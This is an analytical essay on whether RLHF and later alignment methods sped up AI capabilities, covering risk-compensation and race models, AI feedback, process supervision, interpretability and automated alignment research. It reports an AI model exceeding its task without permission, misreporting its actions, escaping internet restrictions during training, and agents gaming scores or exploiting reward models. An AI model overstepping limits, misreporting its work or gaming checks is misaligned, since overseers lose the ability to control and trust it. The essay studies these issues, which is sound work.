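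He did not defend everything called RLHF research. He wanted each project to be justified by an argument that it addressed an important failure, not by a vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He was most interested in failures too rare to show up in the training data, questions whose answers human supervisors cannot easily judge, cases in which a model's answers leave out information it seems to have, and small-scale versions of the dangerous failures.

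By this standard, making a chatbot's ordinary answers slightly more pleasing would not count as alignment research without some further reason. Christiano was still excited about straightforward improvements, such as having AI help people give better feedback. He expected these to also make products more useful, and only tentatively thought the overall effect would be good.

### Training the large models

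In his other main concession, Christiano said that the big argument for a negative impact was the involvement of safety-minded people in training large language models, rather than RLHF.

Some critics went further and claimed that GPT itself had begun as an alignment strategy. Christiano said this was false. Researchers at Google with no particular interest in alignment had invented the transformer, and Radford had introduced GPT's pre-training method at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. One of these critics looked into it and agreed with Christiano. The concession therefore concerns only the decision to make the models much larger.

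That decision is hard to separate completely from RLHF. In Coconote's transcript of a late 2024 conversation among Anthropic's founders, after saying that RLHF was the whole reason for scaling, Amodei called this the "intertwinement of safety and scaling" and said the founders still believed in it. The transcript also gives an earlier motive. People at OpenAI had worried that AI might become very powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with people, and language models seemed to guarantee that AI would learn much unspoken human knowledge.

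If RLHF was even part of the reason for building GPT-3, someone judging the whole research programme should count some of GPT-3's effects against it, even though they were not a side effect of the method. A defence based only on what RLHF did to finished models leaves out these effects, which on Christiano's own view are probably the larger harm.

Christiano also said it was reasonable to regard OpenAI's release of ChatGPT as a "really destructive decision". This criticism shifts some of the responsibility from the people who developed RLHF to the company that used it, though the alignment team had helped prepare the method for commercial use.

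### What the other researchers have said

Christiano has discussed the side effects of RLHF in much more detail than his former colleagues. Schulman, speaking to Patel in 2024, mostly discussed whether the resulting models are dangerous. He said that training them with RLHF "does feel very safe", because the model is only trying to produce a message that pleases a person and has no concern about anything else in the world. He made an exception for models that carry out long sequences of actions with tools, which might have reasons to do strange things along the way. He also thought that companies might need to slow down and coordinate if AGI came much sooner than expected, but in none of these remarks did he say whether RLHF had brought AGI closer.

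Amodei has defended combining scaling with safety since leaving OpenAI to run Anthropic. He told Fortune in September 2023 that scale alone does not give a model the right values. That is a reason to do alignment research on large models, but it does not address the charge that such research made building them more attractive. In late 2024 he said that Anthropic's founders still believed in the link between safety and scaling, which suggests that he had no general regrets, but he did not weigh the benefit against the time lost.

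Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has made no readily available statement about whether RLHF sped up AI. His prediction that RLHF would not scale is a separate claim, since a researcher could believe both that it will eventually fail and that it was worth developing early, which was roughly Christiano's position.

Irving's career is further evidence of how the original plan turned out. He spent eight years in industry, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and came to think that alignment was advancing far too slowly compared with capabilities, according to a TIME profile from his time at what was then called the UK AI Safety Institute. Even if AI companies wanted to put safety ahead of economic pressure, he said, "they are not in a position where that's easy to do". He joined the institute to work on coordination instead.

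He was still worried in March 2026, when he was chief scientist of the renamed UK AI Security Institute. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he explained why the theoretical understanding of machine learning was still fragile and why current safety techniques might fall short. Later, as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence, he told 80,000 Hours that governments should already have begun to slow the race towards such systems.

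In these remarks, Irving did not blame RLHF for the speed of that race. But he and Christiano had developed RLHF so that better methods could follow, and after eight years in industry he doubted that they were following fast enough. This weakens the claim that starting early gave alignment a useful lead.

The researchers are well placed to report their own intentions and expectations. Christiano's admission that he misjudged how large the models needed to be is especially credible, because it counts against his own work and few other people could have known what he expected. But the researchers have no such advantage in judging what Google or Microsoft would have done without them, and some still have a stake in the answer. Amodei runs a company that sells large models, and in October 2023 Christiano sat on the trust that was due to choose most of that company's board.

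Christiano acknowledged part of this problem. He thought people probably underestimate the risks of their own work, because they become attached to it and because the person least worried about a project is the one most likely to do it. That selection also affects the retrospective record, since someone who decided in 2016 that RLHF would speed up AI too much, and worked on something else, would have no famous paper to defend and would not be interviewed about whether they regretted it.

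## Can alignment that works still increase the danger by speeding adoption?

Christiano weighed the time lost to RLHF against the safety gained. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written a book on neural networks, thinks that alignment research can increase the danger even when it works. He first argued this in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) and developed it in *ASI existential risk*, the text of an April 2025 talk. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

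### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen argued in 2023 that practical alignment work made AI attractive to customers and investors, and acceptable to governments. He contrasted ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which rapidly learned from users to use racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he wrote, AI would still be getting minor mentions on the inside pages of newspapers. He compared this work to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs exploded at random, nobody would build them, and there would be no nuclear threat.

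Successful alignment work makes AI easier to sell, which gives companies a reason to pay for it but also brings superintelligence closer. Nielsen called this work "market-supplied safety" in 2025.

Finally, Nielsen argues that superintelligence would be dangerous even if people stayed in control of it. A deep understanding of nature can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine and electronics, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would quickly uncover a "recipe for ruin", meaning a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity. Aligning one system to refuse dangerous requests would not prevent this, because other people would build or modify systems that comply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful in producing pandemic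 agents. Armed forces would also want versions with fewer restrictions, and governments and other institutions might adapt too slowly.

In 2023 Nielsen admired Christiano's essay on RLHF but thought it only partly addressed how much the work would hasten dangerous systems. He did not quite oppose practical alignment work, but called it a dilemma because safe systems might be impossible without it. By 2025 his view had hardened, and he wrote that it almost never makes sense for one more person to work on market-supplied safety. He believed that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he said he desperately hoped he was wrong.

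The history of RLHF only partly supports the commercial side of this argument. Nielsen wrote in *Which Future?* (2026) that Tay's failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop techniques such as RLHF. But Christiano was already writing about the idea in 2015, before Tay existed, and for other reasons. Tay may have influenced how companies later used the method. Bad behaviour also does not reliably keep a chatbot off the market. Microsoft, for example, kept Sydney running.

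Nielsen's claim that companies would pay for practical alignment anyway is also in tension with the claim that working on it makes extinction more likely. If they would, a safety-minded researcher who does the work adds little safety but also little speed. That researcher has wasted an opportunity, which is much less serious than raising the risk of extinction. The more serious charge applies only to people who are hard to replace or who bring the work forward, as Christiano said he had done.

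In June 2025 Nielsen added a postscript criticising his own essay. He rejected most of the objections he raised, but made concessions in some of his answers. He said he had never meant that nobody should align AI. He argued that alignment is one part of making superintelligence safe, and compared relying on it alone to trying to reach the Olympics as a swimmer by training only the arms. He also acknowledged that people in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times their destructive power, and that better institutions had prevented it. But he thought it foolish to assume that institutions would improve fast enough again.

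When asked what people should do instead of alignment, he wrote "I wish I knew". He favoured slowing AI down and building up governance and defences outside the AI companies, but such work will rely more and more on AI, and so may strengthen the companies. He also admitted that he had simplified by assuming that cheap superintelligences would follow the first one, which will probably be extremely expensive. If they followed slowly, governments would have longer to prepare.

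### Risk compensation

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose people use an AI tool a million times a month and it causes harm once in every 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times a month. An alignment method halves the rate of harm per use, but use triples because the improved tool is more popular. The tool now causes harm 1,500 times a month, 50% more than before.

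Total harm is the harm per use multiplied by the number of uses. If a method reduces the harm per use to a fraction f of what it was, total harm rises when use grows by a factor of more than 1/f. A method that halves the harm per use therefore increases total harm if it more than doubles use, and one that removes 90% of the harm does so if it increases use more than tenfold. Growth that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the method. For example, if a tool caused 1,000 harms and its use would have tripled anyway, it would have caused 3,000 harms without the method. Halving the harm per use prevents 1,500 of them.

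This calculation suits harms that come in small amounts with each use, such as bad medical advice, but it fits Nielsen's worry less well. A system that can design a pandemic virus is dangerous if one person uses it once, and another million homework requests don't add to that danger. For such risks, wider use matters mainly because it pays for the next, more powerful system. A lower rate of ordinary harm may not help either, since a method can make a model more polite and accurate without changing the chance of a catastrophe. That chance depends more on how powerful a system developers choose to build and release when they think it is safer.

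### A model with one developer

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell gives RLHF as a possible example of risk compensation, because a method that makes AI more reliable may make companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

In his model, people outside an AI lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it is deployed. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is

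P = exp(−C/S)

so capability lowers it and safety work raises it. The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the value it puts on life without the AI. It chooses C to make (C + k) × P as large as possible. The answer is C = S − k, or no deployment at all if S is no greater than k. The table shows what happens if k is 10.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses (C) | Chance of survival |
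|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 12.5 | 2.5 | 82% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% |

If the lab had kept capability at 10 when safety work doubled from 20 to 40, the chance of survival would have risen from 61% to 78%. Instead, the lab tripled capability, and the chance fell to 47%. The lab values the extra capability more than the lost safety, so its choice makes sense by its own standards, but everyone else bears the risk too.

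The result depends on k. If the lab considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe (k = 0), the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work others do. If it considers life without AI even worse, safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell thought a positive k was more typical.

The result also assumes that useful capability has no limit. If the lab could use a capability of at most 10, doubling safety work from 20 to 40 would raise the chance of survival to 78%, because the lab couldn't use the extra safety to add more capability. Aviation has gone through both stages. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight.

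Trammell expected risk compensation to offset only some of the benefit of a safety improvement in most cases, partly because people take time to respond. He did not claim that the effect was large for AI. One reader objected that AI companies were not holding back much for the sake of safety, so safer technology would give them little reason to go faster. Trammell agreed that companies showed little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change as AI became more dangerous.

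### Models of a race

Competition gives developers another reason to use a safety improvement to build more capable systems. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three co-authors studied this in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes. In the model, a company's level of safety limits the performance it can reach. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, provided it avoids a disaster. After an alignment breakthrough, it can offer the same performance more safely or take more risk to beat its rivals. Competition can push companies to take so much more risk that they lose the entire safety benefit.

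The exception is when companies already operate at a level where higher performance is prohibitively expensive. In the model, a safety improvement then always reduces risk. Safety research therefore reduces risk most reliably when companies care little about safety, because those companies are the most likely to have pushed performance to that limit. A safety breakthrough can also raise total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considered this highly unlikely in practice.

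*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a more worrying result with a related model of two rival states. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and, in the paper's example, a 25% chance of moving up a level each round. A state can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster, unless the state has reached level 3, when it can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 0.3.

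Suppose one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and deploying the most powerful version either can build has a 21% chance of causing a disaster. Both states can then settle on caution, because neither gains by abandoning it alone. They wait, and deploy a weaker version with a 5% risk only if the state that is behind catches up at level 2. Now suppose safety researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version to 16%. Waiting is no longer stable, and both states deploy that version immediately. Under the draft's assumptions, this raises the overall chance of a disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements would lower it again, but only to about 5% even if the most powerful version became almost as safe as the weaker one.

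This example starts from the safest behaviour that either state could sustain. If the states had been racing recklessly at 21%, the same improvement would have made a disaster less likely. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the technology eventually becomes completely safe if the states wait, which makes waiting more attractive than it might be with AI.

In these models, risk compensation occurs only if the danger would otherwise have made developers hold back. A 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh has two firms that share the risk of a disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms in that model can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. But when people played a simplified AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), their unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition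 rather than the level of risk. If companies behave the same way, making AI safer would lead them to take little extra risk. A game is weak evidence about companies, though, because a real disaster would harm them far more than a simulated one harms a player.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can hold back a model over alignment concerns, as OpenAI did in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human supervision, in October. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

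In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission and did not always report its actions accurately. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. But it was also less likely to show "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up on difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles.

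Better alignment would probably have allowed an earlier release. If OpenAI had known how to keep the model within its limits without making it give up too soon, customers could have had a more capable agent in October. This supports Nielsen's claim that alignment speeds adoption. It also suggests that at least one leading company now shows the restraint that Trammell's reader found missing. If so, a safety improvement could erode that restraint.

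The same decision can encourage people who want AI to advance more slowly, because it shows that unsolved alignment problems can delay a product. Free Press Journal reported that The Wall Street Journal called the decision one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry's progress.

However, OpenAI shelved only the release. It planned to find the cause of the problem and keep refining the model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6. News reports that week gave no new release date. If the main danger comes from a system's power, a model that stays inside the company is still a concern. OpenAI's reasons may have been partly commercial, since few customers want an agent that misreports its own work.

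In a separate incident on 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI stopped that training run about two and a half hours after its monitoring raised an alert. It then halted training, evaluation and use of its most powerful models with outside tools until it had further precautions in place.

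### Would less alignment research make AI safer?

Neglecting alignment would slow AI only if companies refused to release badly aligned systems, and they sometimes release them. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Those tests may not reflect the safeguards on the public version, but they show that a newer model can behave worse in some respects and still reach customers. One company's restraint also does not bind its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which presents another 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, finds that splitting the industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

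If companies go ahead anyway, less alignment research means that more of the powerful systems they build will be beyond anyone's control. Governance can limit who builds such a system and when, but once one exists, only alignment makes it less likely to turn against the people who built it. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence dominates the world, aligning it is the goal after all. Nielsen replied that alignment still served a larger goal and that the market would supply plenty of it. He thought alignment work had probably brought superintelligence closer while making it less likely that a single one would dominate, and called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

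Nielsen's own account of markets supports a stronger version of Byrnes's objection. *Which Future?* argued that markets supply safety well when customers quickly notice a failure and suffer the harm themselves, but badly when the harm takes a long time to appear or falls on other people. Deceptive alignment would be a failure of the second kind. A deceptive model would look like a good product, so companies have little commercial reason to pay for research that would expose it. By this standard, Nielsen should support such research. But it may also have commercial uses. A method that detects when a model is hiding its aims might also have detected GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports and helped OpenAI release the model.

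Whether alignment research reduces the total danger then depends on the size of the two risks. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% from loss of control and 10% from people misusing powerful AI. Alignment research halves the first risk, but by speeding up AI it raises the second to 15%. If we add the two for simplicity, the total falls from 30% to 25%. If the risk from loss of control had started at only 6%, the total would have risen from 16% to 18%. Both results assume that the lost time increases the risk of misuse by half. That seems too much for the few weeks that Christiano and Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, but it would be more plausible for a method that brought powerful AI forward by several years.

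## Have later alignment methods had the same side effect?

RLHF alone probably did not bring powerful AI forward by years, but several methods with similar side effects might do so together. Later alignment research gives some idea of how unusual RLHF was. Some of it made training cheaper or improved models' mathematical ability, while other safety training has made models much worse at reasoning.

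### Feedback from AI instead of people

RLHF usually needs tens of thousands of human judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced some of these with a model's own judgements. The method is named after the short list of written principles, or constitution, that guides it. They started with an assistant that RLHF had taught to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They asked it for something harmful, then told it to criticise its answer using one of the principles and rewrite the answer. In one example, the assistant recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and rewrote the answer to advise against it. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on the rewritten answers.

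The next step was a version of RLHF. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the one that better followed a principle. The reward model was trained on these choices, which replaced human labels of harmfulness, and on human judgements of helpfulness.

The main safety purpose of Constitutional AI was to prepare for systems whose work people cannot fully check, by having AI help supervise AI. Bai and colleagues also wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead of dodging the question, and training goals that anyone could read. Finally, they wanted to work faster, since AI feedback lets a developer change the goal without collecting new labels from people. That speed is just as attractive to a product team as to a safety team.

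Crowd workers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful RLHF models, though they were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favored the new method. The method improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, both of which customers want, but the comparison did not test general capabilities.

The larger side effect is that this kind of training became cheaper. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. It improved on supervised fine-tuning even when the feedback came from the same model that was being trained. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the low price let people experiment who could not previously afford to. It recommends that beginners try AI feedback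 first, but predicts that larger operations will add human feedback later. A 2026 review with the same main title agrees that AI feedback can match human feedback on some tasks at a much lower cost, but warns that it inherits many of RLHF's problems.

Developers of more capable systems have used AI feedback directly. Anthropic trained its Claude models with it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's use of it to train a model that reasons at length before answering. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers to ordinary questions. It judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek used the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a reward model for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had used AI to judge harm but people to judge helpfulness, so DeepSeek adopted the general idea of AI feedback rather than Anthropic's full method.

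AI feedback contributed little to R1's reasoning, however. DeepSeek trained reasoning mainly with rewards that a program could check, and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. Using preference rewards for longer risked teaching the model to exploit the reward model. AI feedback had much the same side effect as RLHF, because it made turning a strong reasoner into a pleasant assistant cheaper. Its counterfactual effect is probably smaller than RLHF's, because once models could judge text well, any company with a large labelling bill had a reason to try them in place of human labellers.

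### Rewarding each step of a solution

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through bad reasoning. Outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, rewards the bad reasoning too. Process supervision judges each step instead. Its safety purpose is to train models to reason in ways people can follow and approve, so that the models are less likely to find a harmful shortcut to a good score.

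OpenAI's main test of the idea was *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which Leike and Schulman co-wrote. A model built from the base version of GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to competition problems. People marked each step as good, bad or neutral until they reached the first mistake, producing about 800,000 labels. A reward model learned to predict these labels and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. For example, a solution with two steps that each have a 99% chance of being correct and a third with a 30% chance scores 0.29.

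For each test problem, the model wrote many solutions and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The picks were right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On exams published after GPT-4's training data was collected, process supervision led to correct answers on 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models in these tests had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues then used their large reward model to label the same sets of solutions for training smaller reward models. Process supervision again gave better results, at every set size. An earlier study, which Irving co-wrote, had found little difference in final accuracy between process and outcome supervision on primary-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues thought the results differed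 because the two studies had used different amounts of step-by-step feedback.

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, since the safer method also performed better. OpenAI limited this claim to mathematics and hoped that the gain would encourage adoption. A reader of the LessWrong post of the same name objected that the experiments had measured only capabilities and had connected them to safety by analogy. The objection is fair, because the researchers did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions and so could not show that process supervision made its reasoning safer. They measured a gain in performance, which *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) put at about 8% over outcome supervision and listed alongside other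 cheap ways to improve a model.

The best-documented of the later reasoning models did not depend on this method. If developers had built those models on it, it would be a stronger example of a capability externality than RLHF, because the gain was in reasoning itself. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by rewarding only correct final answers and the required format. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* lists rewarding individual steps among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define and hard to check, and models learned to exploit the reward model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already recommended checking answers by rule wherever possible, because a rule is harder to manipulate.

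Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses outcome rewards and that scores for individual steps are often noisy, though they are still trying to make step rewards work. The method's original strength was picking the best of many solutions, but it has become less useful for this with stronger models. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) tested separate step-by-step reward models on answers from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The reward models gave little or no benefit, and sometimes did worse than taking the most common answer.

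OpenAI has published much less about how it trained its reasoning models, so process supervision may have played a larger part there. On the public evidence, though, process supervision's negative alignment tax did not last. Companies can drop a method they adopted for its performance when another performs better, and developers found that outcome rewards were simpler and worked well at large scale, even though Lightman and colleagues considered them less safe.

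### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Its safety purpose is to let people check how a model reaches its answers, and perhaps what it is aiming at, without relying only on its behaviour. This would be especially useful against deceptive alignment. Researchers mostly examine models rather than improve them, so any side effect on capabilities usually depends on what other people build with their findings.

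In the discussion where Hendrycks blamed the InstructGPT work for hastening ChatGPT, another participant predicted that interpretability would help people invent better architectures. The participant's example was H3, a state-space model that Fu, Dao and colleagues had introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation, but such models had been worse at predicting language.

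To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested the older state-space models on small artificial tasks. One task came from interpretability research at Anthropic, which had found that transformers develop "induction heads", parts of the network that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came after it. In a story that has already mentioned Mrs Dalloway, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". The older models did this poorly, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to do it well. A small model that combined H3 with two ordinary transformer layers then predicted web text slightly better than a transformer of similar size.

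Interpretability therefore helped inspire H3, but its contribution was limited to a good test of something state-space models lacked. Researchers were already developing these models, and the other main task, which tested whether a model could recall associated pairs, was older than the work on induction heads.

Hendrycks replied that he could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research. He also had the impression that researchers who build and test models were not getting ideas from it for improving accuracy. Christiano thought the side effect was often far from zero, and was most likely when the research really explained what a model was doing. H3 was an experimental design rather than part of a leading model, so it did not contradict Hendrycks's statement.

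Later developments slightly weaken his position. Mamba, a state-space model that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, adapted H3's design and again used induction as a test. In 2025 Nvidia replaced most of the attention layers in its Nemotron-H models with a later version of Mamba. This connects an interpretability finding to a major company's models, but through several other inventions, and the main benefit was speed rather than accuracy. Companies also keep the designs of many leading models secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether interpretability has influenced those models in other ways.

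### AI systems that do alignment research

Christiano hoped that moderately superhuman AI could help with the alignment problems that people had not solved. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried an early version of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to correct ten common faults in other models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

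Four AI agents first surveyed the literature on a fault. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80%, it closed half the gap. The program took the geometric mean of the scores on several tests, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests but made no progress on a third scored zero. It also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

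The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. The agents found a better method for each of the seven faults these researchers addressed, after about six hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

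Chen and colleagues did not test whether the agents could also speed up capability research. Their check rejected methods that made a model less capable, but a method that made it much better at mathematics would have passed, so the check provides little evidence about a possible side effect. The procedure does not require a safety goal, so an agent that can survey a field, try a training method, read its score and try again could instead work towards a higher score in programming. This should be easiest where half an hour of training is enough to show whether an idea works.

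Even if Opus 4.8 does speed up capability research, most of that speedup would not be a side effect of this project, because Anthropic built the model for general use. The project itself contributed the system that organises the agents, and Chen and colleagues published its code. In single trial runs, removing the shared forum cut the share of the gap that the agents closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. The forum and the survey would probably help with capability research too, but other developers could build a similar system and may already have done so.

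A more direct side effect could be faster releases. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The data contained only about 2,400 examples. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its methods, so the result may look better than it would in ordinary use. Still, if alignment training becomes this quick, it will reduce what Leike called the time-to-deployment tax, and powerful models may reach customers sooner.

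Those models might not be safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, warns that automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. They could catch this partly because the faults they studied have public tests. A company might use the same agents on problems without good tests and then release a model sooner because of a mistaken result.

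### Safety training that makes models worse

Some alignment methods clearly do not increase capabilities. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three models that other researchers had trained to reason at length and trained them to refuse harmful requests. They used 1,000 examples from either SafeChain, a dataset whose examples contain long reasoning, or DirectRefusal, a dataset whose examples contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The table shows the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B, on three tests of mathematics and science and on a set of harmful questions.

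| Stage of training | Average score on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before it learned to reason at length. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7 points, compared with 31 for DirectRefusal, but left far more harmful answers. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the science test score from 49.5% to 41.4% without making the model any safer.

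These losses are probably larger than a careful developer would accept. Huang and colleagues added safety training after reasoning training, whereas DeepSeek mixed the two. The last stage of R1's training combined rewards for correct reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model's score on hard programming problems rose slightly, from 33.2% to 34.4%. But the finished model still gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's own test questions on sensitive subjects. A separate filter reduced this to 8.5% but raised the share of questions refused from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek therefore avoided a loss in reasoning partly by leaving some of the safety work to the filter.

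DeepSeek also accepted slightly lower accuracy to make R1's reasoning easier to read. R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the tax on reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. It also cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples can give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by using rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies had reduced the tax but not removed it.

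Chen and colleagues' comparison with human researchers suggests the same thing, though it used small models. Even people who had published on the fault in question had difficulty making a model safer without making it less capable. On three of the seven faults, none of their proposals both passed the capabilities check and improved results on every safety test.

### Which kinds of method have the side effect?

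AI feedback is the clearest later example of the side effect, because developers use it directly and it lowers the cost of making a model that customers like. Process supervision produced a larger measured gain in reasoning, but DeepSeek tried it and dropped it, and there is little public evidence that other leading reasoning models depended on it. The argument that interpretability has had the side effect is that it inspired capability research. For automated alignment research, the evidence so far shows only that the same procedure could be used for capability research, and Chen and colleagues did not use it that way.

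RLHF was therefore not unique, but none of these later methods has had as large a documented commercial effect. The side effect is most likely when a method gives developers a cheaper or more precise way to train a model towards a goal, because they can use the same method for other goals. Training a model only to refuse harmful requests is much less useful for other purposes. It also tends to make the model worse, so companies have a reason to do as little of it as they can.

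## Can the side effect be measured, and should researchers avoid it?

The side effect of RLHF is easier to see now than in 2017, when researchers had only used the method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a questionnaire and a simple test so that safety researchers would look for such effects before publishing.

### Risk sheets

The questionnaire, called an x-risk sheet, has 15 questions that researchers answer about their own paper. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Eight questions are about how the work could make advanced AI safer, and six are about its relation to general capabilities. Researchers must describe one way their work might hasten general capabilities or existential risks, and tick a box if the work helps with any of a long list of goals, including reasoning,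 planning, helpfulness and executing clear instructions.

OpenAI's researchers would have had to tick this box for InstructGPT, because they trained it to be helpful and follow instructions. They would probably have had to tick it for the 2017 experiments too, since the list includes sequential decision making. The sheet would have given some warning about RLHF. But a tick doesn't show whether a paper will bring powerful AI forward by an hour or a year, and Hendrycks and Mazeika did not treat any single answer as decisive.

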